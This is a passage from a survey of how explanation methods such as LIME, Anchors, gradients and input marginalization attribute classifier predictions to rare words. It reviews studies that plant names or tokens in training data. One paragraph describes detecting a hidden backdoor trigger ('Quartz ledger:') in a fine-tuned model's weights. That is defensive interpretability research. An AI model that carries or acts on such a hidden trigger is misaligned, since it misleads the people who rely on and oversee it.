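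Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in IMDb reviews, which is closer to how rare words occur naturally. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 24,862 short review extracts, in which one "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and one "bad" actor only in negative ones. They varied how many training reviews contained each name, then put the names into test reviews with the opposite sentiment. The table gives the average accuracy of four models on negative reviews, first with the original actor's name and then with the "good" actor's.

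| Training reviews with the planted name (approximate) | Accuracy, original name | Accuracy, "good" actor's name | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.5% | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 7 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 1.7 |
| 25 | 78.3% | 70.4% | 7.9 |
| 75 | 69.9% | 33.4% | 36.5 |
| 250 | 76.8% | 3.6% | 73.3 |

With about 250 planted reviews, the name overrode nearly everything else in the text, while with two or seven it had little effect on average. With 25, the effect varied widely between runs, and accuracy fell by about 15 points for two of the models but by less than one point for the other two. The names, such as Morgan Freeman and Meryl Streep, were well known and probably appeared often in GPT-2's pretraining data, so they were rare only in the fine-tuning data.

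The researchers traced the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. These heads responded to the name and shifted the prediction towards a label before the model had processed the whole review. Switching them off reduced the average drop in accuracy from about 30 points to 6 and hardly changed accuracy on reviews with the original names.

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into an explanation method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It scores a token by how much the relevant heads draw on it and how strongly the information they take from it favours one label. To test HTA, they put the "bad" actor's name and a random name into the same positive reviews and measured how well the scores separated the two names. HTA and LIME did better than integrated gradients, and HTA had the widest gap between planted and random names. They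 didn't test the gradient norm, which was the best method for BERT, so it is unclear whether it would also be the best for GPT-2.

The rarest names are a problem for methods like HTA. When only a few training reviews contained the planted name, more parts of the model were involved, and the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names. That could simply mean the model had barely learned the link.

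On ordinary reviews, the three methods disagreed, much as other methods had over "eastwood". In a review that ended with "Rating: 4/10", HTA scored "10" highest, LIME scored "vampire" highest, and integrated gradients scored "annoy" highest. In another review, HTA's top token was the last piece of "Tarantino", which Eshuijs and colleagues consider a possible natural shortcut. LIME and integrated gradients both scored "idiot" highest.

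### An experiment with truly rare words

To test whether explanation methods can detect reliance on rare words, researchers could combine the two designs. They would add new tokens to 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 training texts, placing each token only in texts with the same label. They would leave the texts' original labels unchanged, so that the link between token and label resembles one that arises naturally by chance. They would then train a second set of models on the same texts, with the same tokens spread evenly across the labels.

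A rare token won't decide every prediction, so near-perfect accuracy on planted texts would no longer work as a check. Instead, the researchers could give the same test text to both sets of models and compare the probabilities. Any consistent difference over several training runs would come from the link between the token and the label. Deleting the token and measuring the change would be simpler, but it would favour leave-one-out and LIME, which also delete words and measure the effect.

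Each explanation method would then get two scores at each frequency: how often it ranks the token first when the link changed the prediction, and how often it does so when the link had no effect. A high second score would identify methods that highlight any unfamiliar token. Repeating the experiment with words that are common in pretraining would show whether it matters if a word is rare in both pretraining and fine-tuning or only in fine-tuning.

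### Tests on larger language models

No published study appears to have repeated the full planted-word test on a current large language model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods, including LIME and gradient times input, on six language models and seven prompts. It removes the tokens that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's score for its response falls. This shows whether those tokens affect the score, but the researchers don't know in advance which tokens should rank highest. The test also tends to favour methods that score tokens by removing them.

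*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that both main families of explanation methods have a built-in weakness. Gradients measure the effect of a tiny change in a token's vector, which may not match the effect of removing a whole word. Methods that remove or mask words measure that effect, but on altered texts of a kind the model may never have trained on. To address this, the paper proposes including such texts in training.

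The gradient norm worked well on BERT but may not work as well on these models. *TracLLM* (2025), which looks for the passages in a long prompt that caused a model's answer, reports that gradients were noisy and gave worse results than its own method. But that task differs from finding a single decisive word in a short review. *TracLLM* added up the gradient norms of all the tokens in a passage, so hundreds of small, noisy scores could outweigh one large one.

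### When nobody knows what to look for

In the planted-word test, the researchers knew which tokens to look for and explained only texts that contained them. A developer usually has neither advantage. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem with image classifiers (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and made some of the models rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

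When the tag was in the image and the researchers knew about it, attribution methods usually highlighted it. For the dog photographs, the explanations had a similarity of 0.71 to 0.88 with an ideal explanation that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. But for models that did not use the tag, the similarity was still 0.73 to 0.81, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that the model relied on it. The planted-word test couldn't measure this kind of false alarm. The methods also did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

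They then explained images without the tag, as a developer unaware of the problem might do, and concluded that the methods could not reliably expose the models that depended on the tag. The numbers behind this conclusion are hard to interpret. On hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced explanations whose similarity between the two kinds of model was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own guideline. So the explanations did differ, but those of two ordinary models trained separately might differ just as much.

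In one study, 200 people saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. When the classifier relied on a shortcut and participants had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among participants who had been warned, only those using a method that tests for concepts chosen in advance clearly rejected it, with a median of 2.

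Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain information about an unknown shortcut even if people don't notice it. They trained 100 image models with a shortcut and 100 without, then trained another classifier to predict from an explanation which kind of model had produced it. When the shortcut was a small square in the corner of the image, this classifier was right 80% of the time with attribution maps and 89% with lists of influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing.

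The gap was wider for images that had no square and didn't belong to the class linked to it, with 59% for attribution maps and 86% for influential images. However, the classifier had learned from explanations of 70 other models with the same shortcut. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut has no such examples.

Token scores can only highlight words that appear in the text being explained. They can reveal a shortcut based on the word "lighthouse" only if the developer happens to explain one of the few reviews that contain it.

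### Tracing a prediction back to training examples

Influence-based explanations identify the training examples that most affected a prediction. Measuring this effect exactly would require retraining the model without each example in turn, so researchers approximate it. Some methods estimate how the prediction would change if an example had slightly more weight in training. Others find the training texts that the model represents most similarly to the test text.

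Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, combined this approach with token scores. Their method finds influential training texts and then highlights the tokens responsible for that influence. They tested it on a BERT classifier trained on 5,000 IMDb reviews, using 100 test reviews that contained a numerical rating such as "8/10". For each test review, they checked whether a number from 1 to 10 was among a method's five highest-ranked tokens.

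| Method | Reviews with a number in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.7% |
| Gradients alone | 64% |
| Integrated gradients alone | 78% |
| Influence alone | 0% |
| Influence with gradients | 98% |
| Similar training texts with integrated gradients | 53% |
| Similar training texts with a word-based classifier | 99% |

The best combinations beat token scores alone, but one combination did worse than integrated gradients alone. It is also unclear how many of these hits were correct, because only 38% of the predictions flipped when the researchers changed the ratings to contradict the reviews. A method that listed the rating in 99% of reviews was often pointing to a number that hadn't determined the label, although it may have affected the probability.

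Bastings and colleagues add that Pezeshkpour and colleagues turned gradients into token scores by averaging each gradient's components, a method that performed poorly on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' own test. Using the gradient norm instead might have made both the token scores and the combinations more accurate.

Nine graduate students tried to identify words that the researchers had planted in the training data. They looked at ten misclassified reviews for each method and could test their own inputs on the model. They found 47% of the planted words with the combined method, 32% with integrated gradients and 4% with influential training texts alone. Reading whole reviews to see why they were influential was evidently too hard, and most participants gave up early.

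None of these tests involved rare words. In one version of the student study, each of six adjectives would have appeared in roughly 400 training reviews. The combined method would also need adapting to find rarer words. It ranks tokens by how often they come up across about 1,000 training reviews (the 500 most influential and the 500 least), so a word that occurs in only six reviews can come up at most six times.

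Looking at the few most influential training reviews could work better. If "lighthouse" decided a prediction, the six training reviews that contain it should be among the most influential, and a developer who saw the word highlighted in all six would have good reason to suspect it. But this still requires a test review containing the word, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe the need for a suitable set of test examples as the biggest weakness of their approach. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022) instead combines token scores across a whole dataset, which covers more texts but again makes it hard to rank rare words against common ones.

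Another option is to search the model's weights, which requires no test texts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that reads the early layers of a fine-tuned model and scores every token in its vocabulary. In one example, where the hidden trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without any information about the phrase. The researchers also trained the model on harmless decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording, and finding those did not count as a success. A chance link learned from six reviews would probably leave a much weaker trace in the weights than a deliberately trained trigger.

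## How explanation methods can distort the role of rare words

A rare word can top a list of important words, or be missing from it, because of how much the model relied on it or because of how the explanation method calculates its scores. Researchers have tried to separate these two causes by working out what some methods do on very simple models, and by measuring how removing words from a text changes neural classifiers' outputs.

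### How Anchors ranks words

Anchors searches for a short set of words that preserves the prediction, called the anchor. It tests each candidate set on many copies of the text in which every word outside the set has a 50% chance of being replaced with UNK. The models that Lopardo and colleagues analysed take TF-IDF values as input. UNK never occurs in the documents used to compute the IDF weights, so its value is zero, and replacing a word with UNK is the same as deleting it.

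On a linear classifier, an idealised version of the Anchors algorithm provably adds words in order of coefficient times IDF until the prediction is stable enough. This product, c, is the amount each occurrence of a word adds to the score. An occurrence outside the anchor survives in half of the copies of the text that Anchors samples, so it adds c/2 on average, while an occurrence inside the anchor adds c every time. Including the words with the largest c is therefore the quickest way to stabilise the prediction.

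In a collection of 9,999 documents, a word found in nine of them has an IDF of log(10,000/10) + 1 = 7.9, while a word found in 4,999 has an IDF of log(10,000/5,000) + 1 = 1.7. If their coefficients are equal, the rare word ranks higher, and the common word would need a coefficient 4.7 times as large to rank equally. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) derives the same order for FRED, a later method that also looks for a small set of decisive words.

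The explanation distorts nothing so far, because IDF is part of this model's input and one occurrence of the rare word really does move the score 4.7 times as far. But the anchor doesn't show where that influence came from. The model may have learned a large coefficient from the labels, or the word may rank high because of an IDF weight set before training began. A developer can tell which by looking at the coefficients. If the IDF weight is the cause, changing the weighting will help more than changing the training data.

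The distortion starts when words repeat, because Anchors ranks words by the effect of a single occurrence. Suppose the rare word occurs once and the common word six times, again with equal coefficients. The common word contributes more in total (10.2 against 7.9), but Anchors still adds the rare word first. LIME would put the common word first, because it deletes all occurrences of a word together. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) showed that LIME's score for a word in a linear model is approximately the coefficient times the word's full TF-IDF value, which includes the count.

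A repeated word can disappear from the explanation. Lopardo and colleagues describe a model that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If each word occurs once, the anchor contains both. If "very" occurs five times, all five occurrences are removed in only 1 of 32 copies. Keeping "good" alone then preserves the label in 96.9% of copies, which is above the required 95%. "Very" therefore drops out of the anchor, although the label still depends on it. With four occurrences, the figure is 93.8%, and "very" stays. The software produced this pattern in 100 test runs, with some random variation.

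Most rare words occur once in a text, so this effect mainly hides common words and makes the remaining rare words look more important. It could also hide a name that a reviewer repeats five times.

### Does this hold for neural networks?

Lopardo and colleagues also trained feed-forward networks on TF-IDF values and replaced the coefficient in their rule with the gradient. They then compared each anchor with the words the rule predicted. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. Two three-word sets that share two words have a similarity of 0.5.

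| Model and reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression, confidence below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 3-layer network, all | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3-layer network, confidence below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10-layer network, all | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10-layer network, confidence below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

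The rule works best when the model's confidence is low. When confidence is high, many different short anchors preserve the label, and the software picks one more or less at random, which can even be a word with no influence. In one test, Lopardo and colleagues gave the word "indie" a coefficient of zero, but it still appeared in four of the ten anchors the software returned most often.

This randomness is less of a problem if a single rare word is responsible for a confident prediction. If an anchor left that word out, half of the copies would lack it, and the label would flip too often. The randomness matters more when the evidence is spread over many words, because a rare word may appear in the anchor by chance. Running Anchors ten times on the same text would show whether the word keeps appearing.

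Rare words already have large input values in these networks, as they do in the linear model. BERT has no IDF weights, so the results don't show that Anchors favours rare words in a transformer.

### What else changes when a word disappears

Deleting a word can change how a model treats the words that remain. This happens even in a linear model if the software rescales each text's TF-IDF values to a length of one, as the popular library scikit-learn does by default. Take a text with one rare word (7.9) and four common ones (1.7 each), all with a coefficient of 1 towards the positive label. The score is the sum of the values divided by their length:

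(7.9 + 4 × 1.7) / 8.6 = 1.71

Without the rare word, the length falls to 3.4 and the score rises from 1.71 to 2.00, so leave-one-out would count the word as evidence against the positive label. But multiplying the word's coefficient by its rescaled value attributes 0.92 of the original score to it, more than half. Both calculations are correct, but leave-one-out compares the scores of two texts, while the multiplication divides up the score of one.

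LIME deletes many words at once, so the rescaling affects it more. Its scores also depend on a setting called the bandwidth, which controls how much weight LIME gives to copies of the text with many deletions. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25.

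A text full of gaps or mask tokens may be unlike anything in a neural network's training data. Many researchers object that confidence might then fall because the text is strange, not because it has lost information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words undoubtedly caused the drop.

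Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. Each score is the difference between the model's output for the word and its output for the mask. But the mask never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model's output for it depends largely on the starting weights and the random seed, which therefore affect every explanation.

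Masking a word to measure its importance can give misleading results, and the problem is worse for rare words in models trained from scratch. These models' vectors for rare words are barely trained, so masking a rare word compares one poorly learned input with another.

### Choosing a replacement

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing tokens. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and SST-2 with ten random seeds each, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least when they substituted mask tokens or blocked attention to the removed tokens so that the rest of the model ignored them. On SST-2, deleting tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did, and replacing tokens with vectors of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens did.

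Filling the gaps with words proposed by a language model regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best method, even though it should produce the most natural text. Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar input, but that interpretation is doubtful here because the new words can add evidence of their own. If the language model replaces "boring" with "great", the text is still natural but its sentiment changes, whereas a mask token only removes evidence.

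The number of missing words also matters. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured the drop in BERT's accuracy on SST sentences, SNLI pairs and MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset with about 300 tokens per example.

| Change to the text | SST | SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| One token replaced using BERT | 2.2 points | 4.9 points | 0.2 points |
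| Many tokens deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 points | 25.7 points | 17.9 points |

Some of the loss in the last row is expected, because removing half of a text's words also removes evidence. Still, unnatural inputs seem to be a fairly small problem for leave-one-out on average, while LIME is more susceptible to them.

One solution is to familiarize the classifier with incomplete texts during training. For each training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of what replaced those tokens made almost no difference.

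This training could make the model rely more on rare words, though the study did not test this. Words such as "dull" account for most of the negative label in a full review, but in a copy with 5% of the tokens, "lighthouse" may be the only distinctive word left, so the model is more likely to link it to the label. The explanations might then be more faithful, but to a model that relies on chance links more than the original did.

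Another correction takes less computation and leaves the model unchanged. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure how much the mix of predicted labels shifts when words or image patches are missing. They then fit a small linear layer to the model's outputs so that its predictions on incomplete inputs match those on complete ones. For text, they used Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical exam questions and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". The correction often worked better than retraining or changing the architecture. Changing what replaced the missing parts gave inconsistent results.

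The test of whether the correction improves LIME and SHAP explanations used brain scans, so the benefit for text is still unclear. The correction also uses only the model's outputs, so it can undo a general drift towards one label but can't distinguish a missing rare word, such as "soporific", from a missing common one, such as "the".

### Filling the gap with a likely word

Input marginalization is a version of leave-one-out that avoids gaps altogether. It masks a token, asks BERT for likely replacements, runs the classifier on each resulting text, and averages the results, weighting each replacement by its probability. On the probability scale, the token's score is

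f(x) − Σ p(w) · f(x with w) = (1 − p₀) × (f(x) − average over the other words)

where p(w) is the probability BERT gives to the replacement w, and p₀ is the probability it gives to the original token. The factor (1 − p₀) has nothing to do with the classifier. If BERT is almost certain of the original token, the score is close to zero even if the classifier depends on it completely.

Pham and colleagues show this distortion with an SNLI pair in which one sentence is about people preparing hot air balloons and the other is about people preparing cars. The balloons are essential to the contradiction. But BERT can predict "hot" and "air" from the neighbouring words, with probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.988, so both words get importance scores near zero. The scores stayed near zero each of the three times the researchers replaced the classifier's final layer with random weights, so they can't be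 describing how the classifier makes its decision.

BERT's first guess was often the original token: 49% of the time on SST, 59% on SNLI and 65% on MultiRC. When it was right, it gave that token an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. If the original token has a probability of 0.81, removing it can change the classifier's averaged probability by at most 0.19. The published method compares log-odds instead of probabilities, which can enlarge small differences in probability when the classifier is very confident.

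Rare words are often hard to predict, so this suppression affects them less. Suppose that replacing either of two words with anything else would lower the probability of the label by 0.40. If BERT gives one word a probability p₀ of 0.98 and the other 0.001, the first scores 0.008 and the second 0.40. The unpredictable word looks 50 times as important, although the classifier relies on both equally. *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) gives some evidence that rare words tend to be the unpredictable ones. It adjusts how often a model has to guess each token during pretraining, and the model soon needed less practice on common tokens than on rare words.

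Tokenization can lower a rare word's score. BERT splits "nephropathy", a kidney disease, into "ne", "ph", "rop" and "athy" (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su, 2023, *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization*). If an explanation method masks only "rop", the model can probably infer it from the other three pieces, so each piece could score close to zero when masked in turn. PubMedBERT, a model for medical text, keeps "nephropathy" as a single token, so it could get a high score. Masking all the pieces of a word together would remove this difference.

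BERT may also replace a word with others that have the same sentiment, because it predicts them from the context. After "The acting is fine but the film is", it might well predict "boring" or "bad". A classifier would still label those versions negative, so "soporific" would get a low score even if it alone had decided the label. The method measures what a word adds beyond what its context suggests. It should work much better for "lighthouse", because the likely replacements would be other places or buildings with no particular sentiment.

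The replacements are also likely to be common words. *Rare Words* (2019) found that how well BERT handles a word depends strongly on the word's frequency, and *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that some of the parameters BERT and GPT-2 use to predict words are related to word frequency. A rare word's score may therefore reflect both the word's meaning and the switch from a rare word to a common one.

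### Tests that favour their own method

In its original evaluation, input marginalization seemed better than replacing words with zeros or UNK. Pham and colleagues added plain deletion to the comparison and found that the winner depended on how the test removed the highest-ranked tokens. On SST-2, input marginalization beat deletion when the test replaced tokens using BERT, as input marginalization does (0.492 against 0.507), but deletion won when the test deleted them (0.424 against 0.473). The scores measure how much confidence remains after the tokens are removed, so lower is better.

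Another test removed the top-ranked words from the training data and retrained the classifier. If the explanations found the right words, the new classifier should be less accurate. Deletion did slightly better than filling the gaps with BERT when 10% of the words were removed (74.6% accuracy against 76.2%), and the other differences weren't statistically significant. Filling the gaps with BERT did help LIME, which removes many words at once. With 30% of the words removed, the retrained classifier's accuracy was 70.8% for the BERT version and 77.5% for ordinary LIME.

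However, retraining is a poor way to test whether a method scores rare words correctly, because removing a word that occurs in six reviews barely changes average accuracy, even if that word determined how the model classified all six.

### Confident predictions from one or two words

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the unimportant words rather than the important ones. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the lowest-scoring word, recalculates the scores, and repeats until any further deletion would change the prediction. They explored several deletion orders at once to find the shortest possible reduced input. They scored words using gradient times input, which selected the same words for removal as leave-one-out did.

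Input reduction does not always leave the most informative words. For example, a model had to find the answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" in a paragraph. When the question was reduced to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, input reduction shortened the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing". The model still predicted a contradiction, although the premise also describes people dancing in the street, and its confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.71.

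The researchers then gave people 200 examples per task that the models had answered correctly. The models gave the same answers to the full and reduced versions, but people were less accurate on the reduced ones.

| Task | Average words left | People, full text | People, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph (F1 score) | 2.3 | 81 | 32 |
| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76% | 41% |
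| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 | 76% | 28% |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.5 | 55% | 53% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.5 | 76% | 61% |

People also had no clear preference between the reduced texts and texts of the same length with randomly chosen words. They picked the reduced version 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since the models were never trained to be unsure about fragments. They later tried to fix this with further training. The SNLI results suggest another possible cause. When the researchers gave 150 reduced hypotheses to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction as the original model 81% of the time. Two models are unlikely to share so many random quirks, but they could easily have learned the same links between words and labels from SNLI. People's 61% accuracy on contradictions is also well above chance, so some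 of these fragments may contain real clues.

These models were built on LSTMs or similar networks, but BERT behaves in much the same way. Hase and colleagues searched for the 5% to 50% of tokens that best preserved BERT's confidence. On five datasets, BERT was more confident on these fragments than on the full texts, by 1 to 21 points on average. After they trained BERT on incomplete texts, it was still more confident on the fragments in four of the datasets, but on SNLI it was 14 points less confident. The higher confidence on the other four is less surprising, because their fragments always included the complete question or claim, and most of the long document was probably irrelevant.

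If input reduction leaves only a rare word, that word is enough for the model to make the same prediction when nothing else is present. This doesn't show that the word decided the original prediction, because other words in the text may also be enough on their own. Feng and colleagues also found that importance scores can change completely as words are removed. In a question about a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one other word was deleted. The fragments they show also don't consist mainly of rare words, since "did", "dancing" and "flower" are all common.

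In another example, a low score correctly showed that the model was not using a word that was essential to the question. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph gave different locations for two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest score, and the model was just as confident without it, although a reader would no longer know which team the question was about.

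### Checking one word

If an explanation ranks "lighthouse" first in a negative review, a sensible first step is to repeat the analysis with methods that work differently, such as the gradient norm, integrated gradients and LIME. Leave-one-out and LIME both remove words, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on the word than agreement between LIME and a gradient method.

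An explanation method that disagrees with the rest deserves some suspicion. On Kamp and colleagues' random data, the method that differed most from the others had the strongest preference for certain positions in all six combinations of model and dataset, and the strongest preference for certain words in four of them. But a majority vote isn't reliable, since the gradient norm found nearly all the words planted in BERT's training data while two other gradient methods missed many.

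The next step is to remove the word by three separate methods, which are deleting it, masking it, and blocking attention to it. Each method should remove every occurrence of the word, including all of its pieces. If the probability of "negative" falls by 0.30, 0.27 and 0.33, the choice of method hardly matters. If it falls by 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04, the first drop probably comes from the method. Removing a few other nouns from the same review shows how much the probability changes when any noun is missing.

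The most direct test avoids gaps by swapping the word for others that fit the context. It works best with two kinds of control word. Suppose "windmill" is as rare as "lighthouse" in the training data but occurs equally often with both labels, while "bridge" is common and also evenly split. A developer could take 50 reviews in which any of the three nouns makes sense, put each noun in turn into every review, and average the probability of "negative":

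| Word in the review | Average probability of "negative" (invented figures) |
|---|---|
| lighthouse | 0.62 |
| windmill | 0.48 |
| bridge | 0.45 |

The gap of 0.14 between "lighthouse" and "windmill" would come from something particular to "lighthouse", while the gap of 0.03 between "windmill" and "bridge" would be the most that rarity could explain. The developer would need to test several words of each kind, because any two nouns also differ in meaning. A pretrained model may also have associated lighthouses with gloomy stories before fine-tuning. To check this, the developer can fine-tune the model again without the six "lighthouse" reviews, using several random seeds, and repeat the swap. If the gap of 0.14 disappears, the model learned the link from those six reviews.

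## Remedies: calibration and changes to the training data

Suppose a classifier gives two reviews a 95% probability of being negative, one because of "soporific" and the other because of "lighthouse". A good remedy would lower its confidence in the second prediction but not in the first. Researchers have tried adjusting confidence after training, changing the training data and changing the training objective. They rarely broke down their results by word frequency, so most of the evidence concerns overall accuracy, calibration or robustness.

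### Why temperature scaling can't single out a rare word

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's output scores by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose T on held-out texts so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. With two labels,

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−s/T))

where s is the gap between the two labels' scores. Any T above 1 lowers every confidence.

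In the linear model described earlier, the "soporific" review had a score of 2.87, which gives a confidence of 95%. Suppose "lighthouse" gives another review the same score. With T = 1.5, the confidence for both reviews falls to 87%, and with T = 3 it falls to 72%. No value of T can give the two reviews different confidences, because only s in the formula depends on the text.

Suppose that 200 held-out reviews have this score. In 180 of them the evidence is good, and the model gets 171 right. The other 20 depend on rare words linked to a label only by chance, and it gets 10 right. Overall accuracy is 90.5%, so the best T is about 1.27, which sets the confidence for all 200 reviews to 90.5%. Their expected calibration error (ECE) is now zero, but the model is still overconfident by 40.5 points on the 20 bad cases and has become underconfident by 4.5 points on the 180 good ones.

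Feng and colleagues also object that temperature scaling fits the whole distribution of confidences and not individual inputs. In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) found that temperature scaling doesn't improve leave-one-out explanations. With two labels, it can't change how these explanations rank the words, because dividing all the scores by the same number preserves the order of the confidences.

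### Training a model to be unsure about fragments

Feng and colleagues had shown that they could often cut a text to one or two words without changing the prediction. To correct this, they shortened every training example in the same way and fine-tuned their models to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum covers the ordinary examples x with their correct answers y, and the second covers the shortened examples x̃. H is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when all answers are equally probable. The model therefore learns to keep answering full texts correctly while giving all answers similar probabilities on shortened ones.

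| Task | Accuracy on full texts, before and after | Average words left, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 77.4%, 78.0% | 2.3, 5.0 |
| SNLI | 85.7%, 85.7% | 1.5, 2.2 |
| Questions about a picture | 61.6%, 61.5% | 2.3, 2.9 |

The fragments also made more sense to people, whose score on the shortened questions about a paragraph rose from 32 to 52, although their score on SNLI changed by only a few points. The question about how Tesla spent Astor's money had previously shrunk to "did", with a confidence of 0.91. It now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts of the same length did not produce this improvement.

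This training would push the prediction for the fragment "lighthouse" towards 50%, as it should. But the review of the soporific film would probably shrink to "soporific", and the training would push that prediction towards 50% too, even though the word is a good reason for the label. Feng and colleagues did not measure calibration error or the frequency of the remaining words.

A later test on text classifiers found a much weaker effect. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the Inconsistency Between Word Saliency and Model Confidence*, trained an LSTM, a CNN, DistilBERT and BERT on three datasets. They compared the drop in confidence from removing the highest-scoring words with the drop from removing the lowest-scoring ones. Averaged over their 12 published results, the difference was 0.017 after ordinary training and 0.019 after entropy training.

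A difference in optimizers might explain part of this. Feng and colleagues set λ to 0.001 or less but used a separate Adam optimizer for each sum. Adam rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels out a small λ. If Zhan and colleagues used the same λ with a single optimizer for both sums, the entropy term would have had almost no influence.

Their own method, PCT, raised the average difference to 0.050. It trains a model to represent a text in much the same way when low-scoring words are missing, but differently when high-scoring words are missing. This assumes that the model should rely on the high-scoring words. If "lighthouse" had the highest score in a review, PCT would train the model to depend on it even more.

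### Confidence from similar training texts

Wallace and colleagues replaced confidence with conformity, a measure of how well the training data supports a prediction. After training an LSTM or a CNN, they stored each layer's vector for every training text. For a new text, their method finds the 75 nearest training texts at each layer. Conformity is the percentage of these neighbours that belong to the predicted class. Classifying texts by their neighbours instead of the usual output layer changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points across six datasets.

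The researchers then scored words by how far conformity fell without them. In film-review sentences averaging 20 words, this method highlighted 3.7 words per sentence, compared with 5.8 for ordinary leave-one-out. They also tested 66 positive sentences with phrases such as "terribly impressive". When they ranked the words from most negative to most positive, "terribly" had an average rank of 1.7 with confidence and 7.9 with conformity. The word's usual negative association had less effect on conformity when the context made it positive.

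That is encouraging for rare words, but these experiments tested explanations, so they don't show whether predictions with 90% conformity are right 90% of the time.

The three training reviews that contain "lighthouse" also can't add much support directly, since they make up at most 3 of the 75 neighbours at any layer. If the network has barely learned the chance link between the word and negative reviews, the other 72 neighbours will probably be a mixture of positive and negative reviews, and conformity will be low. But if training has moved reviews containing "lighthouse" among the negative ones, nearly all 75 neighbours will be negative and conformity will be high. The method compares neighbours at every layer, so it could still detect a disagreement in the early ones.

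### Locating the source of uncertainty

CUE, a method from Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), is meant to identify the tokens that make a classifier uncertain. They freeze a fine-tuned classifier and insert a small network just before its final layer. This network compresses the text's vector to 100 numbers and reconstructs the vector from them. They train the network to keep the vector and prediction close to the originals while raising the entropy of the output. CUE then finds which of the 100 numbers contributed most to the change, and which tokens are most closely related to those numbers.

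The table gives the ECE for RoBERTa on four datasets. Label smoothing, a common alternative, trains a model towards targets slightly below 100%.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Label smoothing | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.047 |
| GoEmotions (27 emotions) | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.032 |
| Emotion | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| MNLI | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

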